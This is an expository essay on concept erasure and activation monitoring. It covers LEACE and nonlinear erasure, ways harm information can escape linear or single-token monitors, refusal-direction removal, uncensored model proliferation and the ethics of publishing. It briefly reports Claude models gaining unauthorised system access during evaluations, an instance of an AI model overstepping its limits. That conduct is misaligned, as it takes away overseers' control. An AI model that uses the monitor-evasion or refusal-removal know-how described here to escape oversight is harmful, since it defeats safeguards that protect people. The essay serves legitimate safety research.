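*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses chest X-rays to study concepts that are linearly guarded across a whole dataset but readable within a subgroup. A hospital might share the vectors that an image model computes from its X-rays so that others can build detectors for collapsed lungs. It might not want to reveal which patients have a chest tube, because a tube is a sign of past treatment. Among the dataset's 19,237 images, 88 per cent of those with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without.

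He and colleagues prove that when the diagnosis and the tube are associated like this, any edit that hides the tube from linear readers both overall and within each diagnosis also removes the linear signal of the diagnosis. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for everyone else, whether or not they have a tube. Its average is then 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for those without. Hiding the tube overall requires these averages to be equal, so the score must either stop indicating the diagnosis or differ, on average, between patients with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis.

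The table gives AUROCs on new images for LEACE and for a version that removes the mean differences within each diagnosis instead of the overall mean difference.

| What the reader is looking for | No erasure | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, with a linear reader | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
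| Collapsed lung, with a linear reader | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, with a small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After ordinary LEACE, the vectors would have passed two common checks. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, as the theory guarantees. On new images, the best reader scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a reader could still identify those with a tube fairly well. The main effect of LEACE was to make collapsed lungs harder for linear probes to detect.

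The medical result concerns one pair of labels, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. But leakage was also common when He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using four image models. After LEACE, linear probes averaged AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.55 on new images, while neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90. The within-group version of LEACE had a clear advantage only for strongly associated pairs.

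Even after a concept is completely removed from a representation, other information can make it recoverable. He et al. give an XOR example in which two labels are independent coin flips and the representation records only whether they match. The representation is independent of each label, but anyone who has it and knows one label can work out the other. Similarly, an activation might carry no information about harm by itself but allow a later layer to detect harm when combined with information about the topic.

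### Erasing more than the average

An edit removes a concept only if the activations then have the same distribution for every value of the concept, not just the same average. One approach adds non-linear features, such as the product x₁x₂, and then erases the concept linearly in the larger space. This works for the XOR pattern, where the product is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. But *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that this approach protects only against readers that are linear in the chosen features. A reader that combines those features non-linearly may still find the concept.

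The Obliviator method trains a network to rewrite the activations so that no function of them in a very broad family covaries with the concept. It measures this covariance with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances between functions of the activation and functions of the label. With a suitable family of functions, the HSIC is zero only if the activation and the label are independent. Obliviator is also designed to preserve other information, which conflicts with erasing the concept, so it rewrites the activations gradually over several rounds.

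*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which uses only a projection. LEOPARD searches for a set of directions along which the classes have the same distribution and discards the rest. In the XOR pattern, it could keep x₁ and discard x₂, because x₁ is 1 or −1 equally often in both classes. It would then be impossible to recover the concept, but any other information in x₂ would be lost too.

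Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses the activation into a code and a decoder network reconstructs the activation from the code and the concept's label. Because the decoder receives the label, the code doesn't need to contain it. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and any dependence, measured by HSIC, between the code and the label. In the XOR pattern, the code could be x₁, which is independent of whether a request is harmful. x₂ equals x₁ for harmful requests and −x₁ for harmless ones, so the decoder can recover x₂ exactly from x₁ and the label. The code therefore loses only the information about harm.

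The paper proves that this works in general if the reconstruction is perfect, the code is independent of the concept, and the activation comes from the concept and other content independent of it. The last assumption is hard to satisfy for safety concepts. Much of what makes a request harmful is the thing it asks for, so an edit can't remove all trace of harm and also preserve the topic. In one of the paper's experiments, a prompt's topic alone predicted whether it was toxic with 71.4 per cent accuracy.

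### What nonlinear erasure costs

Several of these papers reused the biography test from *LEACE*, which erases gender from BERT's activations while keeping profession. The first five rows of the table come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the last three, which are approximate, come from Simai and colleagues. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 54 per cent of the time.

| Method | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
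|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM, an earlier method | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM, an earlier method | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | 56% | 61% |
| Autoencoder | 56% | 74% |

Near-complete erasure used to reduce accuracy on profession by about a quarter, and the autoencoder cuts that loss to about 6 percentage points. LEOPARD was less successful at erasing race, as indicated by dialect, from tweets. A probe could still identify race with 57.2 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, and the accuracy of sentiment predictions fell from 75.8 to 70.2 per cent. FaRM and KRaM did better on both measures, with 53.7 per cent for race and 73.9 per cent for sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute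 this to LEOPARD's linear projection, which has to delete many dimensions to remove a concept that the representation encodes non-linearly.

When a probe fails to find a concept, another type of probe may still find it. Simai and colleagues therefore tried three more types on their edited biographies: a different neural network, a support vector machine, and a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the labels of the nearest examples. All three came within 0.6 to 3.1 points of the baseline. But on one of the tweet datasets, the extra neural network reached 52.9 per cent while the nearest-neighbour method reached 57.3 per cent, so trying only the network would have underestimated how much information about the concept remained.

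They also tested for independence directly, without training a probe. They drew 20 samples of tweets at each of three sizes and counted how many showed a statistically significant link between the code and race. With 1,000 tweets per sample, none did. With 2,000, four did, and with 5,000, 13 did in one dataset and 10 in the other. About one in 20 would be significant by chance, so the higher counts in the larger samples show that some information about race remains. Their method comes close to removing the concept, but it doesn't meet the theorem's condition of exact independence.

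### Erasing safety concepts

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tested erasure on concepts closer to the subject of safety monitoring. The method trains a non-linear probe and moves each activation a small step in a direction that lowers the probe's confidence. These steps follow only directions in which nearby natural activations vary, since other directions are more likely to damage unrelated information. The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes two directions along which the classes differ in how their activations vary. Classes can differ in this way even when their averages are equal, as in the XOR pattern, where x₁ and x₂ rise and fall together for harmful requests and move in opposite directions for harmless ones.

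Researchers erased sycophancy, gender and the safety of a response from 13 language models. For each of the 39 combinations of model and concept, they measured how far a new neural-network probe beat the baseline and how much the edit reduced accuracy on a related concept. Among edits that reduced that accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points, probes beat the baseline by an average of 18.6 points after erasure with LEACE. With MANCE++, they were at the baseline on average, although the method couldn't stay within the 3-point limit in two combinations.

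The need for nonlinear erasure varied by concept. For sycophancy, LEACE and the two-direction edit left the probe at 56.3 per cent, barely above the baseline of 56.0. For the safety of a response, the same two steps left it 11.5 points above the baseline, and the rest of MANCE++ reduced the gap to 0.2 points. These models therefore encode a good deal of information about safety that linear erasure doesn't remove.

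The comparison with Obliviator is hard to interpret. In one of the paper's tables, Obliviator stays within a 1-point damage limit in all 39 combinations, with an average leak of 4.3 points. In another, it stays within that limit in only 13, with no leak. MANCE takes about eight minutes to erase one concept from one model's activations, whereas LEACE takes about four seconds. Since MANCE trains against neural-network probes and is evaluated with another neural network, the results could partly reflect concepts being hidden from neural networks rather than removed. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements depend on the probe and don't guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

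Most of these tests edit stored activations, so they don't show whether a language model still works after the concept is removed. Simai and colleagues put decoded activations back into Qwen2.5-7B while it was generating text. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, rose from 3.44 to 2,807, and the text was unusable. Reconstructing the activations without changing the concept did similar damage, so small reconstruction errors were the cause. Encoding the activations with a larger code lowered the perplexity to 10.9.

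### Whether the model was using the concept

Amnesic probing uses erasure to test whether a model relies on a concept. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to erase each of six grammatical and semantic properties from BERT's final layer. Before erasure, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (best constant guess) | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
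|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries well, but erasing that information did not hurt the model's word predictions. Erasing part of speech hurt them a lot. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy isn't correlated with how important a property is to the model. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss of word-prediction accuracy is close to zero.

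That conclusion depends on how importance is measured. If importance means the extra damage compared with removing random directions, the rank correlation is about 0.6. Most of the change comes from grammatical relations, for which INLP removed 738 directions and removing random directions did almost as much damage. Six properties are too few to settle the question. The phrase boundaries are better evidence because they are a clear example of information that is easy to read but apparently unimportant.

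In a second test, BERT predicted masked words. Erasing information about phrase endings reduced its accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, compared with 57.3 for erasing random directions, so the model seems to use that information a little. INLP also prevents only linear classifiers from detecting a property. The edited activations go to a layer that chooses among thousands of words, and a softmax over that many options can still pick up an erased concept. A model that behaves normally after linear erasure may therefore not have used the concept, or it may still be using what the edit left.

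### Concepts that come back

Erasure can also target a model's behaviour, by changing its weights. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods of erasing ten objects and three artistic styles from an image generator. They distinguish methods that steer the generator away from a concept but leave its knowledge intact from methods that destroy its ability to produce the concept. This is much like the difference between hiding a concept and removing it, except that here researchers look for the concept using prompts and other inputs.

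The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. For the third column, the researchers searched for inputs that would bring the erased concept back. For the fourth, the original generator ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited generator ran the rest.

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | After a search for inputs | Finishing an image | Unrelated concepts |
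|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

With ordinary prompts, all seven erasure methods seem to work. But the search brought the erased concept back more than half the time for the three methods that do the least damage to unrelated concepts. The more thorough methods also made the generator worse at everything else, so some of their success may come from general damage.

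Some of the results in the fourth column probably arise because the tests supply the concept instead of recovering it, since a half-finished picture of a church already contains much of a church. This can't explain the differences between methods, because all the edited generators received the same kind of help. Lu and colleagues also found cases in which a weaker test brought back a concept that the strongest test had missed, so passing any single test is limited evidence of removal.

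### The limit on hiding

All of these results concern what particular readers can find. There is also a limit that applies to every reader. The mutual information I(C; Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about C, and is zero only if they are independent. If a process computes Y from H, using nothing else that carries information about C, the data processing inequality states that

I(C; Y) ≤ I(C; H).

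Processing can discard information about C but can't create it.

Let C be whether a request is harmful, Y whether the model refuses, and H the activations of all the tokens at some layer. The later layers compute Y from H, perhaps with randomness unrelated to harm. Suppose half of the requests are harmful, and the model refuses 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. Then the mutual information I(C; Y) is 0.53 bits, where one bit would determine C completely, so H must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about C.

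If the full state contains no information about harm, so that I(C; H) is zero, the model must refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often. Harm also can't be hidden from every possible probe while the model's behaviour depends on it, because the later layers themselves detect it from the state. But a state can contain information that doesn't affect behaviour. For example, models still represented harm after researchers had removed their refusals.

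### Why a monitor can still miss it

The inequality guarantees that the information exists, but not that a practical monitor can use it. The embeddings of a request's tokens, in order, determine its text, so they contain all the text's information about harm before the model has computed anything of interest. But extracting that information requires understanding the request. Even when a refusal depends on the model's written reasoning, as some of GPT-OSS-20B's seem to, the activations on the prompt contain enough information to predict what that reasoning is likely to conclude, but a probe would have to do much the same reasoning to extract it.

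Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the data processing inequality doesn't generally hold for limited predictors such as linear probes, because processing can make information usable to a probe that couldn't use it before. In the XOR pattern, a linear probe can predict harm perfectly from the activation after the MLP, but the activation before the MLP doesn't improve its prediction at all. A linear monitor placed before the MLP could therefore fail even though the model goes on to refuse correctly.

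The inequality also applies to the full state, but a typical monitor reads only one token or an average over tokens. Suppose one token's activation records a fair coin flip, and another's records whether the flip matches the request's label, with heads for harmful and tails for harmless. Each activation alone is independent of harm, so a monitor that reads only one of them could not detect it, however powerful the monitor was. The two together determine whether the request is harmful, and an attention block could combine them at a later layer.

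Finally, an operator has to learn from a limited number of examples. The independence tests on the tweets detected no remaining link to race with 1,000 examples, but often detected one with 5,000. In theory, the problem can be far worse. Suppose a concept is the product of 20 numbers, each equal to 1 or −1 at random. All 20 together determine the concept, but any 19 are independent of it. There are more than a million possible patterns, so 1,000 training examples would cover fewer than one in a thousand of them. A monitor trained on those examples would probably do no better than chance unless its designer guessed the rule. The inequality doesn't rule out harm being encoded this way, though there is little reason to expect ordinary training to do it, and linear probes do find harm in many models.

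## Whether activation monitoring is inherently dual-use

A tool or piece of knowledge is dual-use if it can be used for both protection and misuse. An activation monitor may seem an obvious example, because building one reveals something about where a model represents harm, and someone else might use that to stop the model from refusing. Calling monitoring *inherently* dual-use makes the stronger claim that no choice about who gets access or what is published can separate the two uses.

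### The argument in four premises

The case for the stronger claim has four premises:

1. A monitor identifies a direction in the model's activations.
2. That direction controls the behaviour in question, such as refusal.
3. Someone with white-box access can act on the direction.
4. The monitor, or its publication, adds to what that person could already do.

A monitor can help someone misuse the model in this way only if it meets all four conditions. The argument also tends to conflate two harms: changing the model so that it stops refusing, and preventing the monitor from detecting what the model is doing.

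Blinding a monitor is useful only when somebody else keeps it running, because anyone who runs the weights on their own computers can leave it off. Developers sometimes do this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic had a legitimate reason for running those models without their cyber safeguards, but a thief with the same weights could also run them that way.

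### Monitors in production

Some monitors in use are more complicated than a single direction. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads every exchange while the model writes its reply. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model reads the text, and the system combines their scores:

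final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the result is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. With a threshold of zero, the exchange would go ahead, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a positive probe score.

Anthropic tested the system on real traffic for a month starting in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent of all exchanges for refusal. People hired to break the system spent about 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability, but none found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

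In tests on an earlier Claude model, the probe worked best when it used every layer:

score = w₁ᵀh₁ + w₂ᵀh₂ + … + w_Lᵀh_L + b.

Here h₁ to h_L are one token's activations at the L layers. The probe is linear, but it has a different weight vector at each layer, and no single vector has to detect harm well on its own.

Google DeepMind's probes are further from a single direction. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99 per cent of cyberattack requests buried in very long prompts. This happens because if 100 tokens score 10 and the other 999,900 score −1, the average is still about −1. The probe they selected for further tests passes each activation through a small MLP, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and keeps the highest. It missed 3 per cent of the same requests.

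A non-linear probe does not provide one fixed direction for steering activations. For example, with the XOR detector |x₁ + x₂|, adding (0.5, 0.5) raises the score from 2 to 3 at the harmful point (1, 1) but lowers it from 2 to 1 at the other harmful point, (−1, −1). Someone could compute the direction that raises the score fastest for each activation, but it would change from one activation to another.

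This is a good objection to the idea that every monitor identifies a direction, but it offers little protection, because anyone who can record activations can compute a mean difference without a probe.

### What a monitor and a control vector have in common

A direction that detects a behaviour does not always control it. A better argument for dual use is that an attacker doesn't need the monitor's own direction. The operator builds a monitor from labelled requests and the activations they produce, and the same data yields candidate directions for control. In most of the open models tested, researchers found a candidate that controls refusal.

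The monitor doesn't include that last step, which requires changing activations as well as reading them. It is more defensible to say that monitors and control vectors come from the same materials. This weakens the case for secrecy about monitors, because anyone with the weights could collect requests and record activations even if the operator never built a monitor.

### Four people with different access

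Whether anyone can act on a direction depends on their access to the model and on who runs the monitor.

| Person | Can they change the model? | Does someone else run a monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| API user | no | yes |
| Holder of open weights | yes | no |
| Thief of closed weights | yes | no |
| Customer allowed to fine-tune | partly, through training examples | yes |

An API user has only black-box access, so they can't project out a direction from the model's activations. They also face several safeguards at once, which Anthropic says include access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as well as its classifiers. Attackers can evade monitors by optimising against them, and Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. This limits how much protection a monitor gives, but it doesn't mean that the monitor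 gives the user control over refusal.

Anyone with a model's open weights can change the model freely, and a monitor affects them only if they choose to run it. Many have reasons to run one. For example, a company that builds a customer service assistant on an open model may want to catch customers who misuse it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a free software library for this. A probe can either check each token before the model writes the next one, and stop the reply if necessary, or run in the background without delaying the reply. The company can also choose whether a reply should go ahead if the probe takes too long. Such software makes monitoring easier but adds little for people who want to remove refusals, since they could already read the activations.

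Someone who steals closed weights is in much the same position, except that the developer never meant to release the model. Even if they also steal the probe, they don't have to run it. A group able to steal weights from a well-defended company can probably fine-tune a model too, so published work on refusal directions might only save it some time. Protecting the weights therefore matters far more than keeping the probe secret. If an employee misuses the model on the company's own servers, however, the company can still monitor that use.

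Of the four, only the fine-tuning customer can alter the model while someone else monitors it. The customer supplies training examples, and the developer trains and hosts the model. Arditi and colleagues note that earlier researchers had undone safeguards by fine-tuning, even on benign data. A customer could therefore weaken refusals unintentionally, leaving the monitor as the main remaining safeguard.

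Fine-tuning can also make the monitor less accurate. Suppose a probe has weights (0.6, 0.8) and an offset of −1, and flags any score above zero. Activations for harmful requests average (2, 1) and score 1, while those for harmless requests average (0, 0) and score −1. If fine-tuning shifts every activation by (−1, −1), the averages become (1, 0) and (−1, −1), with scores of −0.4 and −2.4. The probe now misses the average harmful request, but the gap between the two scores is still 2, and raising the offset to 0.4 restores the original scores. If fine-tuning had also changed the difference between harmful and harmless activations, the developer might need a new probe.

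The developer can check whether the probe still works by testing it on labelled requests after each fine-tuning job. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the harm signal survived fine-tuning to reduce refusals, though nobody was trying to hide it. A separate classifier that reads text is a second check. In a system like Anthropic's, however, the classifier sees only what the probe passes on, so if the probe stops working, the classifier won't see harmful exchanges either. A developer could guard against that by also sending the classifier a random sample of the exchanges the probe doesn't pass on.

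### How long closed weights stay ahead

Restricting access to the most capable closed models doesn't settle whether activation monitoring is dual-use, because open-weight models are not far behind. Since January 2026, they have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

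*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public ones and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test more easily than for a private one, so the public results may understate the gap.

These figures suggest that monitoring a closed model delays wide access to its general abilities by months. That delay can still be very useful if others use it to prepare. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that an open model, GLM 5.3, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. A few months' warning that models could do this would let software companies shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

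The gap between open and closed models is short enough that the need for access to the weights is weak reassurance about anything a closed model can do today. However, the gap can be much longer than average for a particular dangerous skill, and large open models need expensive hardware.

### Whether publication makes a difference

Arditi and colleagues argued that publishing their work on refusal only "marginally lowers the bar" for misuse, because people could already remove the safeguards of open models by fine-tuning. They also reported that their method could remove the safeguards of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing.

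This argument is about marginal risk, the harm that publication adds to what would have happened anyway. Suppose 1,000 people want a version of a model that doesn't refuse. Fifty could make one by fine-tuning, and a simpler method would let 500 do it. If everyone has to make their own, the simpler method gives 450 more people what they want. If one of the original 50 would have shared a copy, all 1,000 could have had it anyway, and the method adds only speed and a wider choice of models.

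*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) provides the best evidence that a simpler method matters. It searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original altered models, 8,164 were compressed copies that people can run on ordinary computers, and the rest were merged models and training datasets. The total includes models altered by fine-tuning, so not all of them stem from research on refusal directions. Different repositories can also hold the same weights.

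In November 2025, new software made removal possible for people who knew nothing about a model's internals. The number of original altered models published each month rose from about 89 before then to about 338 over the next four and a half months. The number of people or groups who had published at least one rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

The new software seems to have added to other methods instead of replacing them. In its first month, people used it to make 132 originals, or 55.5 per cent of the total. They made about 106 in other ways, more than the earlier monthly average of 89. If people had merely switched methods, that number should have fallen. Growing interest or new models to alter could still explain some of the increase.

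So "marginally" seems to understate the effect of making removal easy, at least on the number of altered models and the number of people making them. But the jump came more than a year after Arditi and colleagues published their paper. It is better evidence of the effect of convenient software than of the paper's effect, although the software might not have existed without the research.

More altered models do not necessarily mean more harm. 10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend such models, and classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, when altered models became easier to download and run, months before the new removal software appeared. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), earlier research had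 found criminals increasingly using models without safeguards to run malicious services. Many of these people need only one suitable model that somebody else has altered, so a simpler method of altering models helps them least.

Taking down an altered model wouldn't reliably remove it from circulation, because people had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, usually under other accounts. If a publication does lead to more altered models, withdrawing the publication later won't undo the effect.

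### Publishing methods, probes and findings

A general method carries the most risk because people can apply it to future models, but it is also the most useful to defenders, who can test their own safeguards with it. Releasing software that automates the method is a separate decision from publishing it, since a paper can show that refusals are fragile without giving everyone a convenient way to remove them.

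A trained probe is a list of numbers, and what someone can learn from it depends on their access to the model. API users of a closed model can't run the probe because they don't have the activations, and they can't interpret the numbers because they don't know the model's internal coordinates. Someone with the weights of an open model could compute their own directions, so the probe adds little to their ability to change the model's refusal behavior.

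Releasing a probe matters more when a company hosts an open model and uses that same probe to monitor its customers. A customer could then study both the model and the probe in private. They might still prefer to attack the hosted version because they can't afford to run the model, or because the company has connected it to useful tools. The release then makes the monitor easier to evade, even though it adds almost nothing to what the customer could do to their own copy. A company could reasonably publish how it trains and tests probes while keeping the probe it uses private.

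Findings about one model vary more in whom they help. Publishing the location of an effective refusal direction saves others the work of searching for it, but only for that model. A finding that a model still represents harm after it stops refusing mostly helps people who build monitors. Cunningham and colleagues' published finding that probes and text classifiers tend to make different mistakes likewise gives other developers a reason to combine them, without revealing the weights of Anthropic's probe.

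When an operator runs a monitor privately, outsiders may learn a little from which requests the system blocks, but they don't get a direction or the ability to change the model. The argument's last premise is therefore usually false for this use of monitoring.

### The 2023 debate about publishing interpretability

Before refusal directions became well known, researchers who debated whether to publish interpretability work mostly worried that it would help make models more capable. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Hobbhahn and Chan asked in 2023 whether it would do this faster than it helped make models safe. They thought that tools more useful for safety would probably also be more useful for capabilities. They recommended showing work with a high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely.

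At least some evidence supported the worry. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses work on a new model architecture that drew on interpretability research. Its author didn't expect that work to speed up AI much, but saw it as a sign that understanding models better can lead to more capable ones. The author concluded that most good interpretability research should stay unpublished.

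Nate Soares took a less sweeping view in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He thought the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow its growth. But if it succeeded, he thought researchers would need to start keeping some results within a network of people committed not to use them to advance capabilities. One reader replied that interpretability also produces tools, which improve when thousands of people use them, find faults and make small changes. Secrecy would then do more harm than if progress depended on a few theoretical insights.

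Hobbhahn and Chan asked researchers for their opinions. Neel Nanda, later one of Arditi's co-authors, thought that choosing what to study mattered more than deciding what to publish. Stephen Casper similarly said that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it.

Their proposal for limited sharing fits probes better than refusal directions. Developers would lose little by exchanging trained probes and examples of attacks privately. A refusal direction is much harder to keep secret because it is simple to calculate and many people have the models. Sharing it only with a trusted group would probably delay its rediscovery for a while.

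Hobbhahn and Chan also warn that a few publications will account for most of the effect, so a record of harmless publications is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. Most papers on probes probably give attackers nothing useful, but that doesn't show much about a paper that makes a safeguard easy to remove. Researchers should judge such a paper separately from other interpretability papers.

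### Safeguards that survive changes to the model

Whether to publish would matter less if developers built safeguards that don't depend on refusal. One approach is to filter out pretraining documents that would teach the model a dangerous skill, because removing refusals can expose only knowledge the model already has.

Someone with the weights could get around filtering by fine-tuning the model on the missing material or putting it in the prompt. They would have to find the material first, so this takes more knowledge and effort than removing refusals. Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. Requests for help with cyberattacks look much like legitimate ones, so filtering out everything useful for an attack would also make the model worse at protecting computers. Instructions for making a particular weapon may be easier to leave out.

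A test of such a safeguard has to check whether a filtered model's answers would help someone, because the model might attempt every harmful request and still give useless answers. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) examines models trained for safety from the start of pretraining, after their refusal behavior has been removed. It collects answers from 20 models to 100 questions each and uses other language models to sort them into refusals and non-refusals, counting any attempt to do what the user asked as a non-refusal. This measures whether the models are still willing to refuse, but not whether their answers are useful.

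### The strongest case on each side

Supporters of the "inherently dual-use" position can argue that, even if not every detector is a control, researchers can't properly validate a safety direction without learning how to misuse it. To test whether a model needs a direction in order to refuse, researchers project it out, and if the model then stops refusing, they have also shown how to disable the safeguard. On this view, better causal evidence makes a finding more useful to both defenders and attackers, and limiting access only delays misuse until someone shares or steals a comparable model.

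They can also point out that the operator may be the one who misuses the monitor. A probe flags whatever its operator trains it to flag, and Frank's probes could often detect politically sensitive questions outside their training data. A government could use similar probes to find dissidents, and restricting access to the weights would not stop it. A text classifier could do the same job, so activation probes mainly reduce the computation needed, for censors as well as safety teams. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly 20,000 times fewer than the 8 billion or so that a small separate classifier needs.

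The "depends on access" position starts from the fact that a monitor can be useful without causal validation. An operator who wants to catch harmful requests can choose the most accurate detector, whether or not the model uses the information the detector reads. The operator can keep the detector private, and customers can't edit activations. People who hold the weights can already remove refusals by fine-tuning and run the model without a monitor. A probe can therefore protect a hosted model while giving almost no help to an attacker.

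The access position is more convincing for monitoring itself. A private probe on a closed model doesn't meet the conditions of the four-premise argument, and the possibility of censorship is a reason to control what operators monitor, since they could also censor without probes. The "inherently dual-use" position is closer to the truth for causal research on refusal in open models, because the experiment and the misuse can be the same intervention. Whether to publish such research depends on how much easier it makes that intervention and how much harm the altered models could do. The potential harm grows as open models become more capable, so a decision that was reasonable for 2024 models may not be reasonable for later ones.
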